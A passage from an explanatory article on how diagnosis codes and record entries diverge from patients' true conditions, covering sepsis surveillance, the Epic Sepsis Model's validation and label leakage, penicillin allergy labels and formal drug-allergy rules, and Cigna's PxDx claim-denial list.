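| CDC | Counting cases | Blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) |

Sepsis was almost two and a half times as common under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1, although the patients were the same.

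### Claims compared with clinical records

Insurance claims had suggested for years that sepsis was becoming more common and less deadly. To check this, Rhee and colleagues applied one set of clinical criteria to electronic records from 409 American hospitals for 2009 to 2014. A patient had a presumed serious infection if staff drew blood for a culture and gave new antibiotics for at least four days, or for fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital. The patient had sepsis if at least one organ also began to fail within two days of the culture. Signs of organ failure included a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and the start of mechanical ventilation. In 2014, 6.0% of 2.9 million adult patients met the criteria for sepsis.

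Rhee and colleagues then compared these cases with the explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock.

| | Clinical criteria | Explicit codes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in the frequency of sepsis | +0.6% | +10.3% |
| Yearly change in the hospital death rate of septic patients | −3.3% | −7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 69.7% | 32.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 70.4% | 75.2% |

A rise of 10.3% a year compounds to 63% over five years. By the clinical criteria, the frequency of sepsis did not change significantly.

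Part of the rise came from more complete coding. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. But that share grew only about 4% a year, so many of the extra codes probably went to patients who did not meet the criteria. If these patients were less ill, they would also have lowered the death rate among coded patients without anyone receiving better care. Even the smaller fall in deaths measured by the clinical criteria is doubtful, because hospitals were sending more dying patients to hospices. Deaths and hospice discharges combined did not change significantly.

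The accuracy figures come from physicians who read 510 full records without knowing how the criteria or the codes had classified them. The sensitivity of the clinical criteria is uncertain (confidence interval 53% to 92%), but the codes clearly missed more cases. A common alternative counts any patient with both an infection code and an organ failure code, although a claim can list pneumonia and kidney failure without showing that they happened in the same week. Combined with the explicit codes, this method found 66.0% of cases, but its positive predictive value was only 31.0%.

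Rhee and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis has no true gold standard. Many of the apparent false positives were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that the reviewers later ruled out. When the reviewers also counted suspected infections, the positive predictive value of the clinical criteria rose from 70.4% to 87.9%.

The clinical criteria also depend on doctors' decisions. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is a useful sign of sepsis, but hospitals were testing for it more often each year. When Rhee and colleagues included high lactate among the criteria, sepsis appeared to increase by 3.5% a year. For this reason, they left lactate out of their main analysis of trends.

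Codes can also understate growth. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 according to clinical data, but fell by 4.0% a year according to explicit codes. The size of the gap also varies. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, but only 1.0% had an explicit code. No fixed correction could therefore convert counts of sepsis codes into counts of septic patients across these places and years.

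### How far intensive care doctors agree

In France, the doctor who treats a patient in intensive care also chooses the codes, so there is no handoff to a separate coder. Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, tested whether other doctors would choose the same codes. They drew 100 records at random from a research database of 12 French intensive care units. Two senior physicians from other units, both trained in the national coding guidelines, read each two- to three-page record and recoded it without seeing the original codes.

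The other two doctors both chose the treating doctor's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, and neither did in 31%. Of all the codes assigned, only 18% were chosen by all three doctors, and 52% were chosen by only one of them. The overall kappa was 0.26.

The doctors agreed more often on septicaemia, the code list's older term for sepsis in the bloodstream. At least one of them coded it in 15 patients, and all three did in 6. The pairwise kappas, between 0.69 and 0.77, suggest closer agreement than these counts do, partly because they also include agreement on the 85 patients to whom nobody gave the code. At least one doctor coded shock, a dangerous fall in blood flow to the organs, in 31 patients, and all three did in 9, with kappas from 0.51 to 0.60.

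The treating doctor had seen the patient and may have known things that were missing from the record, but the two outside doctors read the same pages and often disagreed with each other. Misset and colleagues suggest that intensive care has no gold standard for diagnostic coding. Intensive care patients often have several failing organs at once, and a doctor can reasonably list the pneumonia, the septicaemia it caused, the shock that followed, or all of them.

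### Codes that come too late

Suppose a man enters an American hospital on a Monday for a hip operation and develops sepsis late on Thursday night. He recovers and goes home, and a few days later a coder adds A41.9 to his claim. The claim shows that he did not have sepsis on admission, but not when it began. The code also does not exist yet at two o'clock on Friday morning, when a warning would be most useful.

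Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, consider diagnosis codes generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a hospital stay. Developers can easily overlook that the final codes are missing during the stay, because they work with archives of completed stays, where those codes appear beside the laboratory results from the first day. A model that uses the codes as inputs will perform very well on the archive, but those fields will be empty when it is used on the ward.

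Developers can still use codes as labels, the answers from which a model learns, because training takes place long after discharge. But the model also learns the errors in the codes. If 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, explicit codes as accurate as those in the study by Rhee and colleagues would mark about 19 of the 60, along with 6 patients who do not have it. The training data would label the other 41 septic patients as not having sepsis.

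Sepsis codes are probably missing most often where doctors thought the sepsis was mild or did not recognise it. The model would then learn to give low scores to the patients whose doctors most need a warning. If the codes were missing at random, the model would underestimate patients' risk but could still learn to rank them correctly.

### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the record software that serves 54% of American patients, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

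Epic trained the model to predict cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Because a bill gives no time of onset, Epic used the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated the model there, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. The model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

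Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is another name for the C-statistic used in the Alberta study, and guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

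Scores reached Michigan's alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays (18%), but the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Many of the septic patients the model found were already receiving antibiotics, and only 183, or 7% of all septic patients, had not received them in time.

Singh attributed the difference to the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. The Michigan team relied mostly on clinical data. It counted patients as having sepsis if they met the CDC criteria, or if they had a sepsis code along with inflammatory signs and organ dysfunction.

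The original model did much better in a study by Cull and colleagues (2023), which identified sepsis from codes alone. As Dutta and colleagues describe it, the study found an AUC of 0.83 and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But they also raise the possibility that the alerts made staff more aware of sepsis, so doctors may have started to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 coded patients die before the change. Afterwards, staff recognise another 50 patients with mild sepsis, of whom 2 die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the alerts have prevented no deaths. Something similar happened to the death rate among coded patients nationally.

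### Records that contain doctors' suspicions

Hospital records also show what staff were worried about. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, found that the timing of a laboratory order often predicted survival better than the test result did. A doctor who orders a blood count at four in the morning usually thinks the patient might be in trouble, so the order is informative even if the result is normal.

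A model can use such orders to make accurate predictions, but the doctor who placed the order learns little from them. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment, and then warn the same doctor about sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict.

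Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. They first evaluated the model on its predictions from the whole stay, then removed the later predictions in two steps.

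| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing. Its AUC fell most when Kamran and colleagues removed predictions made after a blood culture order, which doctors often place when they strongly suspect sepsis.

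Label leakage does not explain the whole drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay there is less information, and the patient may not look ill yet. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar details, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop is about three fifths as large as the first, so the lack of early information may account for more of the first drop than the use of doctors' orders does.

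The method may also have made the early results look worse, which could help explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they examined. That period could end after a few hours for a septic patient, while a patient who never needed treatment could be scored until discharge and so had more chances of a high score.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest matches the result before clinicians had acted, and the highest matches the study that used billing codes to define sepsis. The hospitals and patients also differed, but the choice of what to predict, and from when, probably accounts for much of the range.

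An alert could still help if it made staff act sooner on a suspicion they already had. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that emergency patients with sepsis at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, received antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the warning system and lived longer. But Epic sells the system, and another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The effect probably depends on who receives the alert and what they are expected to do about it.

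### The revised model in 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and told Becker's Hospital Review that it had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, Sepsis-3 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new model learns from cases that meet that definition instead of from bills. Each hospital system also trains it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the original.

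Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, after testing the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. They repeated the test using only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
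| AUC before the patient met Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model hardly gets worse when the researchers remove predictions that came after doctors' orders. This is an improvement on the original model, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients and did worse at every site. The median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

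These AUCs can't be compared directly with the 0.63 from 2021, though, because the earlier study covered admitted patients, while the new one also includes people who visited an emergency department and went home. A model can easily tell a patient with sepsis from one with a sprained ankle. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at their nine hospitals and found an AUC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for emergency patients who were admitted.

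Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so its scores could not influence treatment, but staff at the four health systems received live alerts. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the evidence for Sepsis-3, and so make the patient more likely to meet that definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, and the overall AUC was similar in the silent test, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

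The silent test showed less clearly whether the model depended on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they used only predictions from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. That fits their results for blood cultures and antibiotics, but before the first lactate order the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The patients left in that analysis were probably a different mix, so the two figures are hard to compare.

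False alarms are still common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21.2% of visits and caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

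The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varies, from 29 in Oregon to 14 in Michigan, so each hospital has to choose its own. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30.1% of Michigan's septic patients met the definition before that. Neither study measured whether the new alerts save lives.

### The remaining dependence on doctors

Replacing billing codes with Sepsis-3 gave the model better labels, each with a time. But the computable version of Sepsis-3 uses orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infections. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that their analysis leaves out anyone with sepsis whom doctors never treated for it. A model cannot learn to find such patients from these labels, and an evaluation that uses the same labels will not count them as missed.

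The meaning of a mathematical safety rule about sepsis depends on how sepsis is defined. Laboratory values and timed orders are symbols too, and they are available during the stay, so a program can check Sepsis-3 or the CDC criteria exactly. But under the CDC criteria, a patient has sepsis only if staff gave antibiotics. This makes the rule "every patient with sepsis receives antibiotics" true by definition, so a verifier could prove it for every hospital in the country, but the proof would provide no information about their care.

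A rule about organ failure is less circular but still depends on testing. Rhee and colleagues assumed that missing laboratory results were normal, which is reasonable for counting cases, since doctors tend to test the patients they worry about. A bedside system with the same assumption would treat an untested patient as healthy. A designer could instead require the system to alert a doctor within 15 minutes of any lactate result above a fixed limit. A verifier could check that rule against the record, and the rule would protect some patients, but not those whose lactate nobody measured.

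## The penicillin allergy entry and the rule that relies on it

Doctors can settle most disputed penicillin allergies by giving the patient a dose of penicillin and watching for a reaction. Researchers can therefore check an allergy entry against the patient instead of the chart. They can rarely do this with a diagnosis code; no single test can settle a disputed case of sepsis, for example. One of the simplest safety rules in medicine, never to prescribe a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, relies on the allergy entry.

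### The rule as a formula

Let List(*p*, *t*) be the entries on the allergy list of patient *p* at time *t*. Match(*a*, *d*) is true if entry *a* covers drug *d*, and Ordered(*p*, *d*, *t*) is true if someone orders drug *d* for the patient at time *t*. The rule is then

∀*p* ∀*d* ∀*t*: Ordered(*p*, *d*, *t*) → ¬∃*a* [*a* ∈ List(*p*, *t*) ∧ Match(*a*, *d*)].

In words, whenever someone orders a drug for a patient, no entry on the patient's list at that moment covers the drug.

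Software can satisfy this formula without exception. The list is finite and Match is a table, so the program can look up every entry before it accepts an order, and reject the order if it finds a match. If every order has to pass this check, and nobody can change the list between the check and the order, the formula holds for any list that anyone could ever enter. The proof takes a few lines. (A program that emptied the list before each order would also satisfy the formula, so the designer has to stop the program from editing the list.)

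Most of the medical knowledge is in the Match table. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a hospital in Alabama whose software looks for the same drug, drugs of the same class, and drugs of other classes that might cause a cross-reaction. An entry for "penicillin" needs at least the class match, because amoxicillin and flucloxacillin are penicillins too. A broader table protects more people but blocks more drugs.

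What patients care about is a different rule, in which the allergy itself replaces the list:

∀*p* ∀*d* ∀*t*: Ordered(*p*, *d*, *t*) → ¬Allergic(*p*, *d*, *t*).

The proof extends to this rule if every real allergy has a matching entry, even if some entries are false. Both formulas only forbid giving drugs, so a false entry can't lead the program to violate either of them. A false entry can still harm a patient through the treatment they miss or the one they receive instead, but neither formula covers that harm.

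*Jennifer Birch* (Bower, 2026), a coroner's report, describes such a case. Birch was 27 and had a planned operation in Nottingham in April 2025. The recommended antibiotic was flucloxacillin, but her records listed a penicillin allergy because of a rash she had as a baby, so staff followed the allergy rule and gave her teicoplanin. She had a rare anaphylactic (sudden, severe allergic) reaction to the teicoplanin and died three days later. Bower considered the choice of drug entirely appropriate given the allergy warning. It's impossible to know now whether Birch could have taken penicillin, although most people with such an entry can.

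### How the entry gets onto the list

About 6% of people in England have a penicillin allergy on their records, according to NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025). *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* found a similar share, 6.2%, among 2,890 patients. Of the German patients with a recorded allergy, about 60% reported a rash or hives, and 13% could not remember the reaction. Another 13% described something that was not an allergy, most often nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. Only 9% reported swelling of the airways or trouble breathing, and 6% reported a fall in blood pressure or a collapse.

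Most penicillin allergy entries date from childhood, according to *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*. In a typical case, a four-year-old with a fever might take amoxicillin and develop a rash on the third day. Viruses often cause rashes in children, but the doctor can't rule out the drug and records an allergy, a sensible precaution at the time. Thirty years later, the patient knows only what his mother told him and repeats it to every nurse who asks.

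Some entries never described an allergy. Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile*, studied 64,141 British adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy. Their family doctors had classified about a quarter of these reactions as intolerances or adverse effects, but a rule that only checks for an entry treats them all alike. An entry that was correct when recorded can also become false, because real allergies fade. Blumenthal and colleagues cite evidence that 80% of people with an immediate allergy to penicillin lose it within ten years.

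Clerical errors add more false allergy entries. *Oriel Vasey* (Combes, 2026), another coroner's report, describes an 88-year-old woman in Sunderland whose nurse filled in a funding form by starting from another patient's form. The other patient's penicillin allergy stayed on the form, and someone copied the allergy into Vasey's clinical record. Doctors then ruled out penicillin for her on several occasions. Her family objected that she had taken it before with good results, but her GP could not amend an entry that came from an official source. Combes found no evidence that the error changed the outcome.

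That refusal is understandable. A doctor who deletes a correct entry could cause a death that is easily traced to them, whereas the harm from leaving a false entry alone is spread over years of slightly worse prescriptions and nobody traces it back. In *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care*, an interview study in the north of England, doctors and patients often suspected that an entry was wrong, but the doctors were reluctant to change it. Doctors may also lack the information to decide. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* cites studies in which 30–50% of allergy entries lacked the details needed to judge the risk.

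### Testing people who have the label

*Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the ALABAMA trial, a randomized comparison of allergy testing with usual care in 823 adults with a recorded penicillin allergy. Family doctors had first excluded anyone with a history of anaphylaxis or a serious skin reaction. Of the 365 people tested, 30 (8%) were positive and 335 (92%) were negative. Under usual care, doctors removed only 2 of 446 allergy labels in a year.

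Specialists traditionally begin with skin tests and give a dose by mouth only if these are negative. Few doctors are trained to do skin tests, so the PALACE trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023), tested whether low-risk patients could skip them. The trial ran at six specialist centres in Australia, Canada and the United States from June 2021 to December 2022.

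PALACE used a short score called PEN-FAST to select patients. According to REBEL EM's *The PALACE Trial*, a patient gets two points if the reaction happened within the past five years, two if it involved anaphylaxis, swelling under the skin or a severe skin reaction, and one if it needed treatment. The chance of a positive test is below 1% with no points and about half with four or five. The trial accepted patients with scores below three, though most had zero or one, and excluded anyone with a history of anaphylaxis to any drug.

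| | Dose by mouth straight away | Skin tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 187 | 190 |
| Allergic reaction within an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Immune-mediated events within five days | 9 | 10 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Labels removed | 186 | 186 |

The two reactions within an hour were mild skin reactions that cleared up after one dose of antihistamine. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the direct dose if it caused at most 5 percentage points more reactions than the traditional method. That margin was generous for such a rare event, but the upper confidence limit was 1.24 points, so the result would also have met a much stricter one.

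The trial was too small to show how often a dose causes a dangerous reaction. None of the 377 people had one, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* cites more reassuring evidence from 112 observational studies, in which 0.06% of 26,595 patients, or about 16 people, had a severe reaction. However, allergists supervised those doses, and a patient at home would not have one nearby.

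ALABAMA found allergies in 8% of patients and PALACE in only 0.5%, but much of the gap comes from what each trial counted. The main PALACE result covers a single hour. Over five days, PALACE recorded 19 immune-mediated events among its 377 patients, or about 5%. ALABAMA patients continued the drug at home for three days, and the trial also included people whose risk seemed high enough to need skin tests. Among ALABAMA patients who went straight to an oral dose, 13 of 234 (5.6%) tested positive. Even with a direct test, the label's error rate depends somewhat on how allergy is defined, but under any of these definitions more than nine in ten people could take penicillin.

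### A thousand labelled patients

Suppose a health service enforces the rule for 1,000 people with a penicillin label, and the ALABAMA results apply to them. About 82 are allergic and 918 are not. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 get an infection this year for which penicillin is the best treatment. That is close to the trial, where 18% of patients in the testing group received penicillin for such an infection within a year.

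| | Allergic | Not allergic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the label | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |
| Need penicillin this year | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Effect of the rule on those who need it | Protected from a reaction | Second-choice drug for no reason | |

The rule protects 16 people this year and gives 184 others a worse drug without any benefit. It may still be justified, because one death from anaphylaxis may well outweigh many courses of a second-choice antibiotic. The right balance depends on how severe the 16 reactions would be.

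The example also leaves out the people most likely to be allergic, because ALABAMA excluded them. In the German hospital, 14.5% of labelled patients reported breathing trouble, airway swelling, low blood pressure or collapse. Half of patients with the highest PEN-FAST scores are really allergic. If 145 of the 1,000 had such a history and were allergic at that same rate, the number who are really allergic would rise to about 143, and the other 857 could still take penicillin.

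Measured as in the pneumonia table, the label has a positive predictive value of 8%, or 14% with the severe histories included. The anaemia code D62 did about as badly in the insurer's audit, but hospitals earned more for recording D62, and nobody earns anything for recording a penicillin allergy. So payment is only one reason codes are inaccurate. Without any billing incentives, doctors would still record rashes as allergies as a precaution, patients would still repeat what their parents told them, and few people would want to delete the resulting entries.

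### Resistant infections and *C. difficile*

People with the label receive different antibiotics. Blumenthal and colleagues matched their 64,141 labelled adults with 237,258 penicillin users of the same age and sex who had no label, and followed both groups for about six years. Labelled patients received about four times as many macrolides and twice as many fluoroquinolones, which act on a wider range of bacteria than many penicillins do. They were also more likely to acquire MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists many common antibiotics, and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

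| | MRSA | *C. difficile* |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted hazard ratio (labelled against unlabelled) | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Extra cases per 100,000 people per year | 49 | 27 |
| Share of the extra risk linked to alternative antibiotics | 55% | 35% |

A hazard ratio of 1.69 means that labelled patients were 69% more likely to develop MRSA at any given time. If the label caused the whole difference, the 1,000 people in the example would have about five extra cases of MRSA and three of *C. difficile* over ten years.

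The study can't prove that the penicillin label caused the extra MRSA risk, because nobody assigned the labels at random. People who often need antibiotics have more chances both to acquire a label and to catch MRSA. Labelled patients had received a median of three antibiotic prescriptions in the year before the study, compared with two for unlabelled patients. Blumenthal and colleagues adjusted for this and many other differences, but family doctors' records can't capture everything that makes some people more prone to infection. Nearly half of the extra MRSA risk had no link to the alternative antibiotics in those records. Drugs given in hospital and health differences that the adjustment missed might each explain some of it.

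Most other cohorts had similar results. In *A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy*, 11 of 13 studies found more MRSA among people with the label, though studies with the same weakness can all be wrong in the same direction. ALABAMA avoided this problem by randomising patients to allergy testing or usual care. In the testing group, 18% received penicillin for an infection where it is the first choice, against 3% under usual care. But the trial found no significant difference in treatment failures, hospital admissions or deaths, and MRSA and *C. difficile* were too rare to compare. False labels clearly lead to worse prescriptions and probably cause some resistant infections, but no trial has yet shown that removing the labels prevents any of these infections.

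### Allergies that are missing from the list

The patient's version of the rule depends on every real allergy having an entry, and much less is known about how often one is missing. Researchers give test doses to people with the label, but nobody gives them to a random sample of people without it. The share of real allergies that the list records (its sensitivity) is therefore unknown, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

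The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Margaret McNaughton Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) describes a patient who was given intravenous co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin. Anaphylaxis stopped her heart within 25 minutes. Staff resuscitated her, but she later died in hospital in December 2024. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner issues warning after fatal penicillin treatment* reports that her family doctor's record listed a penicillin allergy, while the hospital's admission record showed no known drug allergies. A verified program that could read only the hospital's record would have approved the order.

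Such gaps between records may be common. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* compared hospital and primary care allergy lists in Madrid and found a kappa of −0.25, worse than chance, mainly because many allergies appeared in only one of the two systems. Five allergies appeared only in free-text notes, where no alert would find them. Sometimes nobody recognises the allergy. In *Patients' experiences of penicillin allergy evaluation*, a woman reacted to penicillin several days into each treatment. Staff suspected airborne or contact allergies and prescribed it again, and the third time she had serious swelling and difficulty breathing.

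A true penicillin allergy can also be recorded as an allergy to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease that isn't an antibiotic. In some prescribing systems, a nurse who types "penicill" into the drug search sees only penicillamine, because penicillin is the name of a group of drugs. NHS England found 315 reports of this mix-up from 2021 to 2023. One patient, in a nursing home, died after receiving penicillin. The other incidents caused little or no harm because staff noticed the error in time.

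People can catch this mistake because penicillamine allergies are rare, and a pharmacist who sees one recorded for a patient who has never had arthritis may guess what happened. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the entry is wrong. Match(penicillamine, amoxicillin) is false, so the program accepts the order, and the proof remains valid.

### Doctors override nearly every alert

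Most hospital software enforces the rule only with an alert, which the doctor can override by choosing a reason from a menu. At the Alabama hospital, Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, for 9,111 patients. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The override rate was 98.7% for penicillins and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Other hospitals have reported rates between 44% and 97%.

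Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's list, and the rest came from the broader matches. In 52% of alerts, the patient had already received the same drug at the hospital after someone recorded the allergy. A program that enforced the formula would have blocked all of these orders, including orders for painkillers that patients had been taking for years.

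But doctors who override alerts this often can exercise little judgement about each one. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. A doctor who dismisses 99 alerts out of 100 may also dismiss the one about a patient with a history of anaphylaxis. Doctors also rarely report errors in the allergy list, and gave "Allergy information not correct" as the reason for only 469 overrides. So the false entry stays on the list and sets off another alert at the next order.

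Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress 52–70% of the alerts by checking whether the patient has taken the drug before. The lower figure is safer because the 70% includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy entry, and for some of them that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a dose given after the entry does not show that the patient tolerated the drug.

### Removing wrong labels

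Health services have tried harder to correct allergy lists since 2025. NHS England told hospitals, family doctors and pharmacies to find every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy and review the entry by 20 November 2026. It didn't let them simply replace "penicillamine" with "penicillin", because some patients are allergic to penicillamine, and others only felt sick after taking penicillin, so the replacement would give them a new false label.

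After Birch's death, Bower asked the health authorities in Nottingham whether they planned to offer penicillin allergy testing in all local hospitals. *ICB to use pharmacists for penicillin allergy de-labelling following patient death* (Marshall, 2026) reports that they are now developing a service that would use existing pharmacy and allergy staff. In October 2026, Australia's society of allergy specialists published new guidance on adult penicillin allergy labels. *ASCIA Updates Risk-Based Guidance for Adult Penicillin-Allergy Labels* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the society's estimate that 2.8 million Australians may report the allergy, although fewer than 1% of the population are thought to have it. Pharmacists have also begun to test some people who had severe reactions more than ten years ago, which *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions*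 describes as reasonably safe.

A negative test doesn't correct the record by itself. In the ALABAMA trial, the researchers sent each family doctor a letter and an electronic request to mark the allergy entry as an error. After three months, doctors had removed the label for 276 of the 335 people who tested negative, and after a year for 321. The other 14 were still recorded as allergic to penicillin.

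Patients can also bring a removed label back. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, telephoned 351 PALACE patients six months after their tests. Of these, 23 (6.6%) still called themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) still avoided penicillin. If one of them mentions the allergy to a nurse at the next admission, the nurse may well put it back on the list.

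Some of them had good reason to be cautious. Eleven of the 351 reported an immune reaction to a new course of penicillin after doctors removed their labels, although none of the reactions was severe. A dated test result is much better evidence than a rash someone remembers from childhood, but a program that treated the result as permanent would still be wrong for about 3% of these patients within six months.

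## Insurers' software that judges claims by their codes

The penicillin rule can fail because an allergy list doesn't always match the patient. Health insurers use a kind of rule that seems to avoid this problem, because it only compares two codes on the same bill. A claim lists what the doctor did, usually as a CPT code, and the reason for it, as an ICD-10-CM code. The insurer's software checks whether that diagnosis is on the insurer's list of those that justify the procedure. Of the decisions that affect individual patients, this is probably the strongest candidate for one that can be made from codes alone.

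### A rule over pairs of codes

A hypothetical insurer pays for a vitamin D blood test (CPT 82306) if the patient has osteoporosis (M81.0), but not if the only diagnosis is fatigue (R53.83). Let *A* be the set of procedure–diagnosis pairs that the insurer accepts, and *X* the set of pairs that it excludes. For a claim with procedure *p* and a set Δ of one or more diagnosis codes, the rule is

Pay(*p*, Δ) ↔ ∃*d* ∈ Δ: (*p*, *d*) ∈ *A*

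Deny(*p*, Δ) ↔ ∀*d* ∈ Δ: (*p*, *d*) ∈ *X*.

In words, the insurer pays if at least one diagnosis justifies the procedure, and denies the claim if none does.

The rule is consistent if no claim meets both conditions, and complete if every claim meets at least one. It is both if each possible pair is in exactly one of the two sets. If a claim has a pair in *A*, the insurer must pay. That pair isn't in *X*, so the claim doesn't also meet the condition for denial. If a claim has no pair in *A*, all its pairs are in *X*, so the insurer must deny it. A computer can check the sets by going through every pair. With 74,879 diagnosis codes and 200 procedures, there are about 15 million pairs, which a laptop can check in a few seconds.

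The check is useful because small errors in such rules are easy to make. If the second formula denied a claim whenever *any* of its pairs was in *X*, the software would have to both pay and deny the claim of a woman with osteoporosis and fatigue. A verifier would find this contradiction before the insurer sent out any decisions.

The formulas also imply that adding a diagnosis code to a claim can turn a denial into a payment, but never the reverse.

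### PxDx at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a list like this for more than a decade. It is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The investigative newsroom ProPublica described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, led the team that drew up the list. The list covers tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. When a claim arrives, the software compares the procedure with the diagnosis and flags any pair that isn't on the list. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, then sign denials of the flagged claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds. The former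 employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

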